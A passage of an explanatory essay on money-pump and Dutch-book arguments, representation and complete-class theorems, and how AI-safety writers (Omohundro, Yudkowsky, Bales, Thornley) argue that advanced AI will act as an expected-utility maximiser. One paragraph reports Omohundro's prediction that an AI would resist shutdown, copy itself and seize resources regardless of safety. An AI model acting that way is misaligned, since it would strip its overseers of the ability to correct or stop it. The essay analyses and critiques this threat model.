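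Gustafsson's reply concerns the third offer, when Mr. S. prefers C but has planned to keep A. If he still prefers C, all things considered, then keeping A means choosing against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. David Gauthier's reason for keeping A anyway is that carrying out the plan leaves Mr. S. better off than if he had never adopted it, since he gets A instead of paying for A−. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason at the start, but by the third offer the alternative to keeping A is C, which Mr. S. prefers.

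Perhaps adopting the plan changes Mr. S.'s preferences, so that he no longer wants C. He then keeps his money, but only by giving up his circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes him unable to accept C, like Odysseus tied to the mast. In that case he could bind himself at the start, an option the original problem did not include. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost high enough that he rejects it, and he then faces the original problem again.

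Mr. S. might instead care about keeping to his plans, or about not being a victim of a money pump, and so prefer "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it". Gustafsson argues that caring about this for its own sake is irrational, because whatever reasons Mr. S. had for the plan no longer apply at the third offer, and the chance he gave up earlier is a sunk cost. Gustafsson made a similar point about another pump in an online reply to a critic, arguing that what an agent could have chosen earlier should not concern him now.

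But history sometimes matters. Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children who tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Before the toss, the mother is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but after Abigail wins, she prefers giving it to Abigail. Gustafsson accepts that this preference is rational, because giving the treat to the winner is fair and fairness is part of the outcome. He must therefore hold that rationality permits caring about fairness but not about keeping to a plan. He acknowledges that this substantially restricts preferences and departs from a purely formal decision theory. It also weakens one attraction of the axioms, that they let people care about anything as long as they do so consistently.

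Johanna Thoma raised a deeper difficulty in 2020. The pump argument relies on two standards of success. The first ranks complete plans by the preferences the woman with the lottery ticket has at the start. She fails this standard by paying $100, because refusing both offers would have been better whatever happened. The second ranks the options still open at each choice by her preferences at that point, and the prediction that she would accept the $1 million after heads depends on it. If she followed only the first standard, she would refuse both offers and lose nothing. She would pay if she followed only the second, but she could say that this was the best result she was able to bring about.

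Gustafsson sees no reason to reject either standard. They never conflict for someone who satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so if they conflict for this woman, he thinks her preferences are at fault. But this is persuasive only if both standards are binding. Resolute choosers reject the second, and people who think that only present options matter can reject the first, both without inconsistency.

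## How sure-loss arguments and representation theorems differ and where they meet

Suppose that every money pump works and that nobody can escape one by sticking to a plan. Mr. S. would then have to give up his circular preferences, and the woman with the lottery ticket could no longer let a coin toss reverse her preferences. This still would not show that either of them must maximise expected utility, because the pumps do not involve utilities. A representation theorem provides the utilities, but only for someone who already accepts its axioms.

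Dutch-book and money-pump arguments have the same form. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) groups them as arguments in which we judge an attitude by the choices it leads to. Such an argument needs a premise about what someone with a given attitude will choose, a proof that certain attitudes lead to bad choices, and a premise that making an avoidable bad choice is irrational. Only the proof is mathematical, whereas a representation theorem is entirely mathematical and does not classify any choice as bad.

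The table also includes the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s for rules that choose an action based on observations.

| | What it is about | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does loss appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch book theorem, with its converse | Credences, read as betting prices | The agent buys and sells at her prices, and the values of bets add up | Some set of bets guarantees a loss exactly when the prices break the probability axioms | Yes, in the conclusion |
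| Money-pump argument | Preferences | The agent foresees her later choices, judges each by the options still open, and will pay something for what she prefers | Rational preferences obey a particular axiom | Yes, as the reason for the conclusion |
| Representation theorem (von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage) | Preferences | The preferences satisfy every axiom on a list | The agent can be described as maximising expected utility | No |
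| Complete class theorem | Decision rules | Each rule has a numerical payoff in each state, and some technical conditions hold | Every undominated rule maximises expected payoff for some probabilities, or is a limit of rules that do | Yes, as dominance |

Money-pump arguments are the only entry that is not a theorem. As Thornley stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*, their conclusions depend on substantive and possibly false assumptions about agents. The Dutch book theorem needs similar assumptions to yield any conclusion about what people ought to believe.

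Some theorems about belief involve neither loss nor preference. Cox's theorem starts from conditions on how plausible someone finds various propositions, for example that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. Under these conditions, the degrees of plausibility can be rescaled into probabilities.

### The two-step argument

Gustafsson combines the two approaches. He uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences satisfy each axiom, though for continuity he has only a near-pump. He then uses a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to conclude that rational preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes maximise expected utility.

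Without the theorem, money-pump arguments only rule out certain patterns of preference. The violinist would learn that her preferences must have no gaps or cycles, but not that one measured indifference settles whether she should take a 0.6 chance of the teaching post or a 0.45 chance of the orchestra post. The theorem also excludes every rival to expected utility at once. With only money pumps, a defender of expected utility would have to refute the rivals one at a time, and there are endless rules like Buchak's for risk-averse agents, which is consistent and easy to state.

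Without money-pump arguments to support its axioms, the theorem is a conditional. People who accept the axioms must accept its conclusion, but they can also reject the conclusion and infer that at least one axiom is wrong. For example, someone who is sure that options 1 and 4 are the sensible answers to Allais's choices can conclude that independence is false. The separate roles of the theorem and the pumps are easy to see in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Money pumps appear in the paper's explanation of why transitivity is a reasonable axiom, but the proof does not use them.

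The money pumps must also support axioms as strong as the theorem requires. Gustafsson notes that his simplest pump for independence supports a version too weak for the theorem, because it rules out only preferences that reverse when lotteries are mixed. For example, a man might rank lotteries by their average winnings but regard all those that average $100 or less as equally worthless. He prefers $200 to $150, but he is indifferent between a 1/4 chance of $200 and a 1/4 chance of $150, since both average less than $100. His preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing never reverses them. Yet they can't be represented by expected utility, because if $200 has more utility than $150, a 1/4 chance of $200 must have more expected utility than a 1/4 chance of $150.

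Gustafsson needs his further assumption to exclude this man, namely that someone who would rather not pay a charge would rather not risk paying it, so the money pumps alone do not establish the first step.

The conclusion covers lotteries whose chances are known. For decisions that depend on the weather or an election, the agent also needs probabilities for those events, and a Dutch book argument could supply them. This risks circularity, because we need probabilities to measure utilities and utilities to make the bets fair. One way to avoid the circle is to start with coin tosses, whose chances hardly anyone disputes. We can use lotteries based on coin tosses to measure the agent's utilities, then use bets with stakes in those utilities to test her credences about everything else. The argument for expected utility in ordinary decisions therefore needs the money pumps, a representation theorem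 and the Dutch book, along with all their premises.

### De Finetti's theorem as a representation theorem

The two-step argument uses sure loss and representation for separate purposes, but de Finetti found a geometric result that serves both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains this result for credences.

We can plot a person's credences in rain and no rain as the coordinates of a point on a graph. If it rains, the truth is at (1, 0), and if it stays dry, it is at (0, 1). Credences that obey the probability axioms are exactly the points on the line segment between these two, because their coordinates are at least 0 and add up to 1. With more possibilities, the segment becomes a solid shape called the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the possible truths.

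Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 lie off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The step from there to her credences, (0.1, 0.1), gives the bookmaker's stakes. He sells her a contract paying $0.10 if it rains and another paying $0.10 if it does not. She pays 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = $0.12 and collects $0.10 either way. Ten times these stakes gives the earlier book, in which she paid $1.20 for $1. If her credences were both 0.4, the step would be (−0.1, −0.1), and the minus signs would mean that he buys the contracts from her. For a point on the line, no stakes guarantee a loss, because a bet that loses at one end gains at the other, or breaks even there if she was already certain of that result.

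To be safe from a weaker kind of Dutch book, which loses in one possible world and gains in none, someone with probabilistic credences must also give every possibility some positive credence. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* claims that probabilistic credences alone are enough. But a woman who is certain of rain puts no value on a contract that pays $1 if it stays dry, so she would give one away. She then breaks even if it rains and loses $1 if it does not.

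The same geometry supports other norms if we replace the possible truths with, for example, the possible chances. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time. According to David Lewis's Principal Principle, credences should defer to chances, so a credence in heads should lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Someone with a credence of 0.8 would pay $0.80 for a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, even though its expected value is at most $0.70. That is a bad bet, but she still gains $0.20 if the coin lands heads.

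For conditionalization, the planned future credences take the place of the possible truths. The woman with the barometer planned to raise her credence in rain to 0.6 if the reading fell. If she conditionalizes when it does not fall, her credence will be 0.125. The average of these two credences, weighted by her credences that the reading will and will not fall, is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.22. Her present credence in rain is 0.20, and the difference of 0.02 matches the $0.02 she lost.

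To get a theorem about preferences, we can drop the prices and let the agent compare bets directly. Write each bet as its gain if it rains followed by its gain if it stays dry. Buying a $1 contract on rain for $0.60 is then the bet (0.40, −0.60). Suppose that her preferences over bets meet these conditions:

- They are complete and transitive.
- She prefers one bet to another if it pays more in every state.
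- Adding the same third bet to both sides of a comparison never changes her preference.
- Small enough changes in a bet never reverse a strict preference.

It follows that exactly one probability function fits her preferences, and she always prefers the bet with the higher expected payoff. This is a representation theorem like Savage's, but simplified by assuming that utility is linear in money.

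Suppose she is indifferent between doing nothing and the bet (0.40, −0.60). By the third condition, she is also indifferent to taking the bet twice, or to taking the other side of it. With the fourth condition, the same goes for any multiple. On a graph, these bets form a straight line through the origin. A bet above the line pays more in both states than some bet on the line, so she prefers it to nothing, and she rejects any bet below the line for the opposite reason. All the bets on the line satisfy

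0.6 × (gain if rain) + 0.4 × (gain if dry) = 0,

so the line has fixed her credences at 0.6 and 0.4. To compare any two bets, she can subtract one from the other and check which side of the line the difference falls on. With three states the boundary is a plane, and with more it is called a hyperplane. The general proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem, on which a flat boundary can always be placed between two convex sets that do not overlap. Here one set contains the bets she prefers to nothing and the other contains the bets that lose in every state.

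A Dutch book shows that no such boundary exists. Someone who prices both contracts at $0.60 is indifferent between doing nothing and each of the bets (0.40, −0.60) and (−0.60, 0.40). By the third condition, she must also be indifferent between doing nothing and their sum, (−0.20, −0.20). But that bet loses money in every state, so by the second condition she must prefer doing nothing. In this setting, constructing a Dutch book is the same as proving that someone's preferences violate the axioms.

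For this reason, the claim in *There are no coherence theorems* that Dutch book arguments don't constrain preferences needs qualifying. They don't constrain preferences among outcomes such as jobs or holidays, but they do constrain preferences among bets if we assume that credences match betting prices.

The overlap depends on the third condition, which is the package principle in another form. That condition fails for the man who needs his last $2 for the bus. It also fails for anyone who values an extra dollar less as she gets richer, as nearly everyone does when the stakes are large.

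Completeness is also needed. The woman who would pay $0.30 for a contract on either tennis player, but would not sell one for less than $0.70, cannot suffer a sure loss. Every bet she accepts has an expected payoff of at least zero if the first player's chance of winning is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Avoiding sure loss guarantees that some probability function supports the bets she accepts, but not that one function represents all her preferences.

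### Wald's complete class theorem

A stallholder has to decide tonight what to sell tomorrow. Umbrellas earn her a payoff of 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, written (4, 0). Sunglasses earn (0, 4), and staying at home is worth (1, 1). Neither kind of stock dominates staying at home, since each does worse in one kind of weather. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose her stock, her average payoff is 2 in either weather, and (2, 2) dominates (1, 1).

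Staying at home also fails to maximise expected payoff, whatever she believes about the weather. If her probability of rain is p, umbrellas have an expected payoff of 4p and sunglasses 4(1 − p). These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, while staying at home is worth 1.

Wald's theorem connects these two failures. He called a decision rule admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule maximises expected payoff (equivalently, minimises expected loss) for some prior, which is a probability distribution over the states before any observation. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the theorem, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, provided certain regularity conditions hold.

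Suppose the stallholder can also check a forecast that is right three times in four, whatever the weather. If she stocks what it suggests, her average payoff is 0.75 × 4 = 3 whether it rains or stays dry, written (3, 3). This dominates the coin toss, and it is the best rule for any prior probability of rain between 1/4 and 3/4. If the prior is above 3/4, she should ignore the forecast and always sell umbrellas, because rain would still be more likely than not even after a forecast of dry weather.

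The proof separates sets in the same way as de Finetti's. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) plots each rule as a point whose coordinates are its results in each state. Since the stallholder can randomise, the available points form a convex set. If a rule is admissible, this set does not overlap with the set of points that improve on the rule in every state, so a straight line can run between them. The slope of the line gives the prior. The line through (4, 0) and (3, 3), for instance, is

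3 × (payoff if rain) + 1 × (payoff if dry) = 12,

and dividing the weights by 4 gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. At (3, 3) the boundary has a corner, and many lines pass through it without cutting into the set. An observer who sees the stallholder follow the forecast can therefore say that she acts as if she had some prior between 1/4 and 3/4, but cannot say which one, or whether she has any opinion about the weather at all.

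The regularity conditions mostly concern problems with infinitely many states or actions. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that without compactness or continuity, some admissible rules are not Bayes rules. Conversely, a Bayes rule can be inadmissible. If the stallholder is certain of rain, she is indifferent between rules with payoffs of (4, 0) and (4, 1), and both are Bayes rules for her prior, but the second dominates the first, so the first is inadmissible. A prior that gives every state a positive probability removes the problem in a finite case like hers, just as positive credences protect against the weaker kind of Dutch book.

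This theorem assumes that payoffs are numbers, and of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Anyone to whom the theorem applies therefore already has complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each state, as *There are no coherence theorems* emphasises. Someone with a preferential gap between more literacy and longer life cannot assign the payoffs the theorem requires. Of the results in the table, this one looks most like a proof that avoiding dominated strategies requires maximising expected utility, and writers on AI safety have cited it for that purpose.

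The coin toss counts as (2, 2) only if the stallholder values an even chance of 4 or 0 at exactly 2. Once the coin has landed, she sells one thing or the other and may earn nothing, when she could have had 1 by staying at home. Wald's theorem therefore assumes that she already maximises expected utility when the chances are known, and adds an argument for doing the same with the weather, whose chances are unknown.

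### Afriat's theorem: cycles in purchases

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that derives utilities from a finite record of what a shopper bought and at what prices. When she buys one basket of goods, we assume she likes it at least as much as any other basket she could have bought with the same money, and strictly prefers it to any basket that would have cost less.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
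|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 she turned down the second basket, although it was cheaper, and in week 2 she turned down the first. Her purchases reveal a cycle of strict preference, so no single utility function can explain both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, if a record of purchases contains no cycle with a strict preference in it, there is a utility function on which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford and more of every good is better.

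If we swap the two baskets, so that she buys more of whatever is cheap, the circle disappears. Each basket then costs $8 when she buys it and would have cost $10 in the other week. One utility function that fits her choices assigns each basket its cost at week 1 or week 2 prices, whichever is lower. The basket she chooses each week scores 8, and nothing else she could buy for $8 that week scores higher.

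Circles of this kind are connected with loss because they always involve an avoidable cost when we add up the purchases. In the inconsistent record, the shopper spent $20 over the fortnight on six apples and six pears, but she would have spent $16 if she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order. An avoidable cost does not always indicate a circle, however. A shopper who buys two apples at $2 each and, a week later, one apple at $1 would have saved a dollar by reversing the quantities, yet her choices still fit a single utility function, since she may have had less to spend in the second week.

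Afriat's theorem therefore derives a utility function from the absence of cycles without assuming completeness, because it only has to explain the recorded choices. A shopper with a gap between two baskets can pass the test if she never had to choose between them, and the utility function will rank them anyway. The theorem also establishes much less than expected utility. The baskets involve no chances, so squaring the utilities in the example would explain the purchases equally well. With lotteries, as the violinist's answers showed, squaring the utilities changes which choices they predict.

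### Christensen's parallel

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, finds the same weak point in the representation theorem argument and the Dutch book argument. Each draws a conclusion about credences from preferences or bets, so each needs a premise that connects them. Defenders have usually supplied this premise by claiming that credences simply are whatever explains a person's preferences.

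Christensen thinks this claim is false, since beliefs explain much besides preferences. An athlete may perform badly because he has little confidence that he will succeed. Patients often improve because they believe they are taking an effective medicine, and no disposition to choose between options explains that. He also imagines someone who gradually stops caring about anything. It seems she could lose all her preferences and still believe that it was raining.

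In both arguments, he replaces the claim about what credences are with a norm for how they ought to relate to preferences, though the norm differs between the two (see the table below). He avoids assuming that rational people maximise expected utility by their credences, because expected utility is normally defined with credences that are already probabilities. His norms are weaker than that assumption and can appeal to people who have never heard of the additivity axiom.

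| | Representation theorem argument | Dutch book argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers directly | Any ideally rational agent | Agents who care only about money and value every dollar equally |
| Link between belief and preference | Prefer the prize that depends on the more probable proposition | Credences justify regarding bets at matching odds as fair |
| Demands on preferences | A full list of axioms, some of them disputed | No such list |

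Christensen holds that the bad preferences in both arguments are symptoms of a defect in the beliefs, which are supposed to represent the world. The defect shows up in preferences because they depend on beliefs. He therefore rejects Armendt's view that the fault lies in valuing one thing in two ways. He also disagrees with Maher, who wanted to give up the Dutch book argument and keep the representation theorem argument. Christensen thinks neither argument is close to conclusive, and that people can reasonably find one more persuasive than the other.

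This seems a fair verdict on their relative merits, but the two arguments support each other less than the parallel might suggest. Someone who thinks a person can be 0.3 confident in each tennis player without any defect will reject the completeness axiom in one argument and the matching odds in the other, for the same reason. The parallel also covers only belief. Even if both arguments succeed, they give no new reason to accept the axioms of preference, because the representation theorem argument assumes those axioms and the Dutch book argument does not use them.

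### One name for two arguments

General reference works often miss this distinction. A widely read online encyclopedia gives "money pump" as another name for a Dutch book. Its article on Dutch books says they show that rational bettors must have credences that obey the laws of probability and preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But its main example is a bettor who stakes a total of $210 on four horses and gets back $200 whichever one wins, because the odds imply probabilities that add up to 1.05. This example has no bearing on the independence or continuity axioms.

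In an online discussion of the encyclopedia's coverage, a critic complained that the Dutch book theorems support norms for belief only, so a reader who finds their assumptions compelling might be misled into accepting the axioms of preference on that basis. Another participant replied that academics use "Dutch book" and "money pump" interchangeably in conversation, and one of the encyclopedia's editors argued that a money pump is just a Dutch book with deterministic bets.

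The editor has some support on the terminology. At least one published dictionary treats the terms as synonyms, and Gustafsson describes Dutch-book arguments in a footnote as money-pump arguments for the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. But the proposed distinction between them fails, since the money pump against violations of independence depends on a coin toss. Whichever name we use, the critic is right about the inference, because Mr. S. can assign coherent probabilities to every horse and still want to trade his three contracts in a circle.

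## The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Philosophers asked whether Mr. S. ought to give up his circular preferences. Writers on AI safety used both kinds of argument to ask instead whether a sufficiently capable machine would give up such preferences by itself, and end up choosing as if it maximised expected utility. If so, we would know something important about such machines before anyone had built one, whatever its design.

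In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) used the example of a chess-playing robot to illustrate what might follow. He argued that, unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody programmed it to.

### Vulnerabilities in place of axioms

When Steve Omohundro wrote *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he was running a company that worked on self-improving AI, meaning systems that understand their own behaviour and can change themselves. He claimed in the paper that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics.

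A representation theorem alone could not support this claim, as Omohundro explained in a September 2007 talk (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). Von Neumann, Savage and their successors had started from lists of axioms, but he said it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular list. He thought a much stronger argument was that a system that breaks the axioms will be worse off for it.

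He therefore rebuilt the theory around what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Every computation and physical action uses them, so even a machine with no interest in money can waste them. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and petrol driving in circles, even if nobody is trying to exploit him.

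The driver knows where each road leads, but the theory also has to cover bets with known chances, such as roulette, and bets without them, such as horse races. Omohundro said that in those cases the vulnerabilities take the form of Dutch books. He stated as a theorem that a system with none of these kinds of vulnerability must behave as a rational economic agent, which maximises expected utility according to its own probabilities.

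To turn this into a prediction, Omohundro needed a reason to think that machines would remove their vulnerabilities. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If these birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have had more offspring. Evolution removes only the faults that put animals at a disadvantage in situations they actually meet, and Omohundro thought this was why people are rational in some situations and not in others. A machine that can inspect its own design does not have to wait until something exploits a vulnerability. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, said that such a machine would consider all possible vulnerabilities and would have an incentive to eliminate them if this did not take too many resources.

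The argument moves here from how an agent ought to choose to how an AI will choose, and a money-pump argument alone can't justify that step. Gustafsson's argument requires only one possible situation, however unlikely, in which Mr. S. would pay. A machine deciding what to repair has little reason to use resources on a fault that will probably never cause it a loss. Omohundro concedes this in his proviso about expense. How much the machine would repair depends on which situations it expects to face and what resources the repair would take, and no theorem determines either.

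Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, was less cautious about evolution. He argued that exploitable organisms tend to die out, so after four billion years of evolution humans should be close to utility-maximisers. He knew that experiments by Allais, Tversky and Kahneman suggested otherwise, and proposed that humans may not have evolved enough yet. If that explanation is allowed, it is hard to see what observation of a living creature could count against the prediction.

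### The derivation and its gaps

Omohundro put the mathematics in an appendix, which Smith summarised. An agent with circular preferences will pay an adversary for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, so an unexploitable agent's preferences must be "transitive (acyclic)". For lotteries, suppose that A is worth $100 to someone and B is worth nothing, but she values an even chance of A or B at $60. A bookmaker sells her the gamble for $60, tosses the coin, and buys back her prize for $100 if it is A or nothing if it is B, which costs him $50 on average. He loses $40 in some rounds and gains $60 in others, but over enough rounds he is almost certain to make about $10 a round. To be safe from him, she must value a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Conversely, an agent that maximises expected utility never accepts a change that lowers it,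 so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades in which it loses money and gains nothing.

Smith admired the proof because it seemed to need almost no axioms beyond not wanting to be "ridiculously exploitable". But he noticed that it assumes something like money, and agents who will pay to reach a better state.

The step about lotteries is weaker than a Dutch book, since the bookmaker can lose any given round. It also applies to people who may be maximising expected utility. Bernoulli's pauper might sell his lottery ticket for 9,000 ducats, although it pays 10,000 on average, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to him than the rest. A merchant who bought many such tickets would make a reliable profit, yet each pauper may be maximising expected utility. If we measure value in money, as in the example, the argument implies that everyone who dislikes financial risk is irrational.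 We could measure it in utility instead, but then it no longer follows that the bookmaker makes money on average.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley identifies two other flaws in Omohundro's paper. One is that Omohundro assumes completeness without establishing it. He rules out circular preferences, takes this to establish transitivity, and assumes that transitive preferences must rank all the options. But the coffee drinker's preferences violate transitivity without forming a circle, and someone with a preferential gap can have transitive preferences without a complete ranking. No single utility function can represent an agent with such a gap, so this flaw is enough to block the derivation.

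Omohundro also overlooks the other gap, continuity. For gambles with known chances, he offered a simpler variant of an argument that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. Green had assumed all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except independence, for which he claimed to provide only "a qualified bolstering".

Whatever its faults, the derivation was an attempt to prove something about loss, and in September 2007 Omohundro was clear that this set it apart from the older theorems. Six weeks later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) attributed the result to the older theorems. He said that the "basic content" of the expected utility theorem of von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann was that an agent who does not behave as an expected-utility maximiser is vulnerable to losing resources with no benefit. (Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann had published a theorem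 in 1963 that, like Savage's, derives probabilities from preferences.) But loss does not appear in any of these theorems. Omohundro repeated the attribution in a lecture the following March.

Critics also repeated this claim. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, says that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that other people or the environment can exploit any decision process that does not maximise expected utility. It objects only to the inference that an AI will therefore be driven to become a maximiser. Omohundro himself accepted that real agents can be only approximately rational. The objection is sound, but the assessment credits the theorem with a conclusion about exploitation that nobody had proved.

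### Yudkowsky's hospital

In an Arbital essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, asks why a machine would conform to expected utility theory just because the theory is popular in universities. He answers with examples in which making inconsistent choices amounts to wasting resources.

Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include a $1 million liver transplant that will save one child, a $100,000 dialysis machine that will save three people, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that will save a hundred. If he pays for the transplant but not the dialysis machine, he could have saved two more people and had $900,000 left over by doing the reverse.

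To avoid this kind of waste, Robert has to act as if a life had a price. For example, he might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more. He need not have a number in mind. If none of his options costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, any price in that range fits his choices equally well. Large items can be exceptions. He can't afford a $200 million programme that saves 100,000 lives, although it costs only $2,000 per life.

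Robert might instead care more about saving children than about saving old people, in which case the number of lives saved doesn't measure what he wants. Yudkowsky addresses this case with an example about fruit. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing, whatever apples and oranges are worth to her. She could not have done this if all her trades had followed one exchange rate. Similarly, if no exchange rate between children and old people fits Robert's spending, he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

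The examples show convincingly how a rule against waste can produce numbers that the agent never thought about. But the goods are certain, so the numbers are only utilities, not probabilities. For uncertain choices, Yudkowsky adapts an example from Allais. A woman prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether she plays, and a switch determines whether she would then get the certain million or the $5 million gamble. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to move it back.

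This pump works only if she does not look ahead. If she knew about the second offer, she could predict that she would accept it, and would see that paying the first penny would gain her nothing. Gustafsson designed his pump for independence to withstand this objection: his victim pays to avoid the later offer.

Yudkowsky does not claim to have proved the general result. A note in the Arbital essay describes the essay's demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He refers the reader to Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that uncertain choices require expected utility, and admits that he does not know how to reduce the theorem to a simple demonstration. His case therefore depends heavily on the number of results. He writes of "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and says that no rival to expected utility has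 nearly as many.

These theorems all assume completeness in some form, so their agreement on it is less impressive than it would be if they started from different assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, list it as an axiom. Wald's theorem assumes a number for every outcome, and the Dutch book theorem assumes a single price at which the agent will both buy and sell a bet. None of them applies to an agent with preferential gaps, so adding more theorems of this kind does not strengthen the case against such agents.

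Yudkowsky also has his own way of getting from "ought" to "will". He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a powerful AI may be incoherent somewhere. But if it is much more capable than we are, we will not be able to tell where, and it will look coherent to us. The essay therefore concludes only that expected utility is the obvious "interim answer" to what such a machine would look like to us, by default and at least approximately. This is more careful than Omohundro's version, because it does not require the machine to have repaired all its faults. Still, being unable to catch an agent wasting anything does not justify crediting it with a utility function, because an agent that had gaps in its preferences but never wasted anything would also look faultless to us.

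### The argument in premises

The philosopher Adam Bales has set the argument out explicitly, for AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans. In his reconstruction, slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. **Exploitability.** For each axiom of expected utility theory, there is an argument showing that an agent who violates it would accept a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
2. **Avoidance.** Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
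3. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy all the axioms and, by a representation theorem, will behave as if it maximised expected utility.
4. **Informativeness.** Knowing this helps us to predict what advanced AI will do.

The representation theorem is used only in step 3, to get from the axioms to expected utility, which is all it can establish. The claim about loss is a separate premise that depends on money pumps. The prediction about AI systems comes from avoidance, which Bales supports by pointing to the work people will put into making these systems competent. Strictly speaking, the argument is complete without informativeness, but a model of AI that predicted nothing would be of little use.

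Bales concludes that exploitability is false, or at least unsupported, because for continuity there is only a near-pump, which does not guarantee a loss.

One could try to repair the argument by claiming that advanced AI will avoid near-pumps too, but Bales doubts this. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, in which case it would pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it, however small. This wouldn't make the system easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit in return for £100, it could consider whether some other use of the £100 had a better chance of doing infinite good, especially since the stranger might be lying.

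We could also drop continuity. Mathematicians have models of agents without it, and even without both continuity and completeness, but we might learn little about what an AI would do from a model with so few constraints. The repair that Bales takes most seriously without modification is to defend the other three axioms with money pumps and assume continuity for simplicity, while remembering that it is an assumption. This seems reasonable for everyday stakes, where a violation of continuity would rarely show. It is riskier if we want to predict how an AI would treat a small chance of an extreme outcome.

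Bales accepts that money pumps can support completeness, transitivity and independence. Thornley denies that they can support completeness. The damage from his objection is harder to repair, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the full versions of the other axioms assume completeness.

### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023, Thornley mainly objected to a shorter version of the argument, which relies on a theorem instead of exploitability. According to this version, sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, so by the "coherence theorems" we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none that justifies this inference.

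| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | A link between violating the axioms and loss |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy other lists of axioms fit expected utility, with probabilities that come from the preferences | The same link |
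| Dutch book theorems | Credences that break the probability axioms, or plans to update them by a rule other than conditionalization, allow a sure loss | Constraints on preferences among outcomes |
| Cox | Degrees of plausibility that meet certain conditions can be rescaled into probabilities | Any mention of loss or preference |
| Complete class | Undominated policies maximise expected payoff for some probabilities | A reason to think that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive to begin with |

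Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, is the furthest from the claim. It concerns a person who gives every proposition a number for how plausible she finds it, on any scale she likes. Her number for "not A" must depend only on her number for A, and her number for "A and B" only on her numbers for A and for B given A. Her rule for combining numbers must also give the same answer whether she groups three propositions as "A and B" with C or as A with "B and C", because both make the same claim. Cox showed that, with some further assumptions about smoothness, any such rule becomes ordinary multiplication when the numbers are converted to a different scale. On that scale, the numbers for A and "not A" can be made to add up to 1.

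Suppose someone thinks in odds, and gives rain 3/2 and no rain 2/3. These numbers add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities, but dividing each by itself plus 1 gives the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If she used her odds directly as dollar prices for $1 contracts, she would lose money immediately, even though her odds satisfy Cox's conditions. Those conditions constrain how her numbers relate to each other, but not what she will pay for a bet or what she wants.

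### Shah's reply

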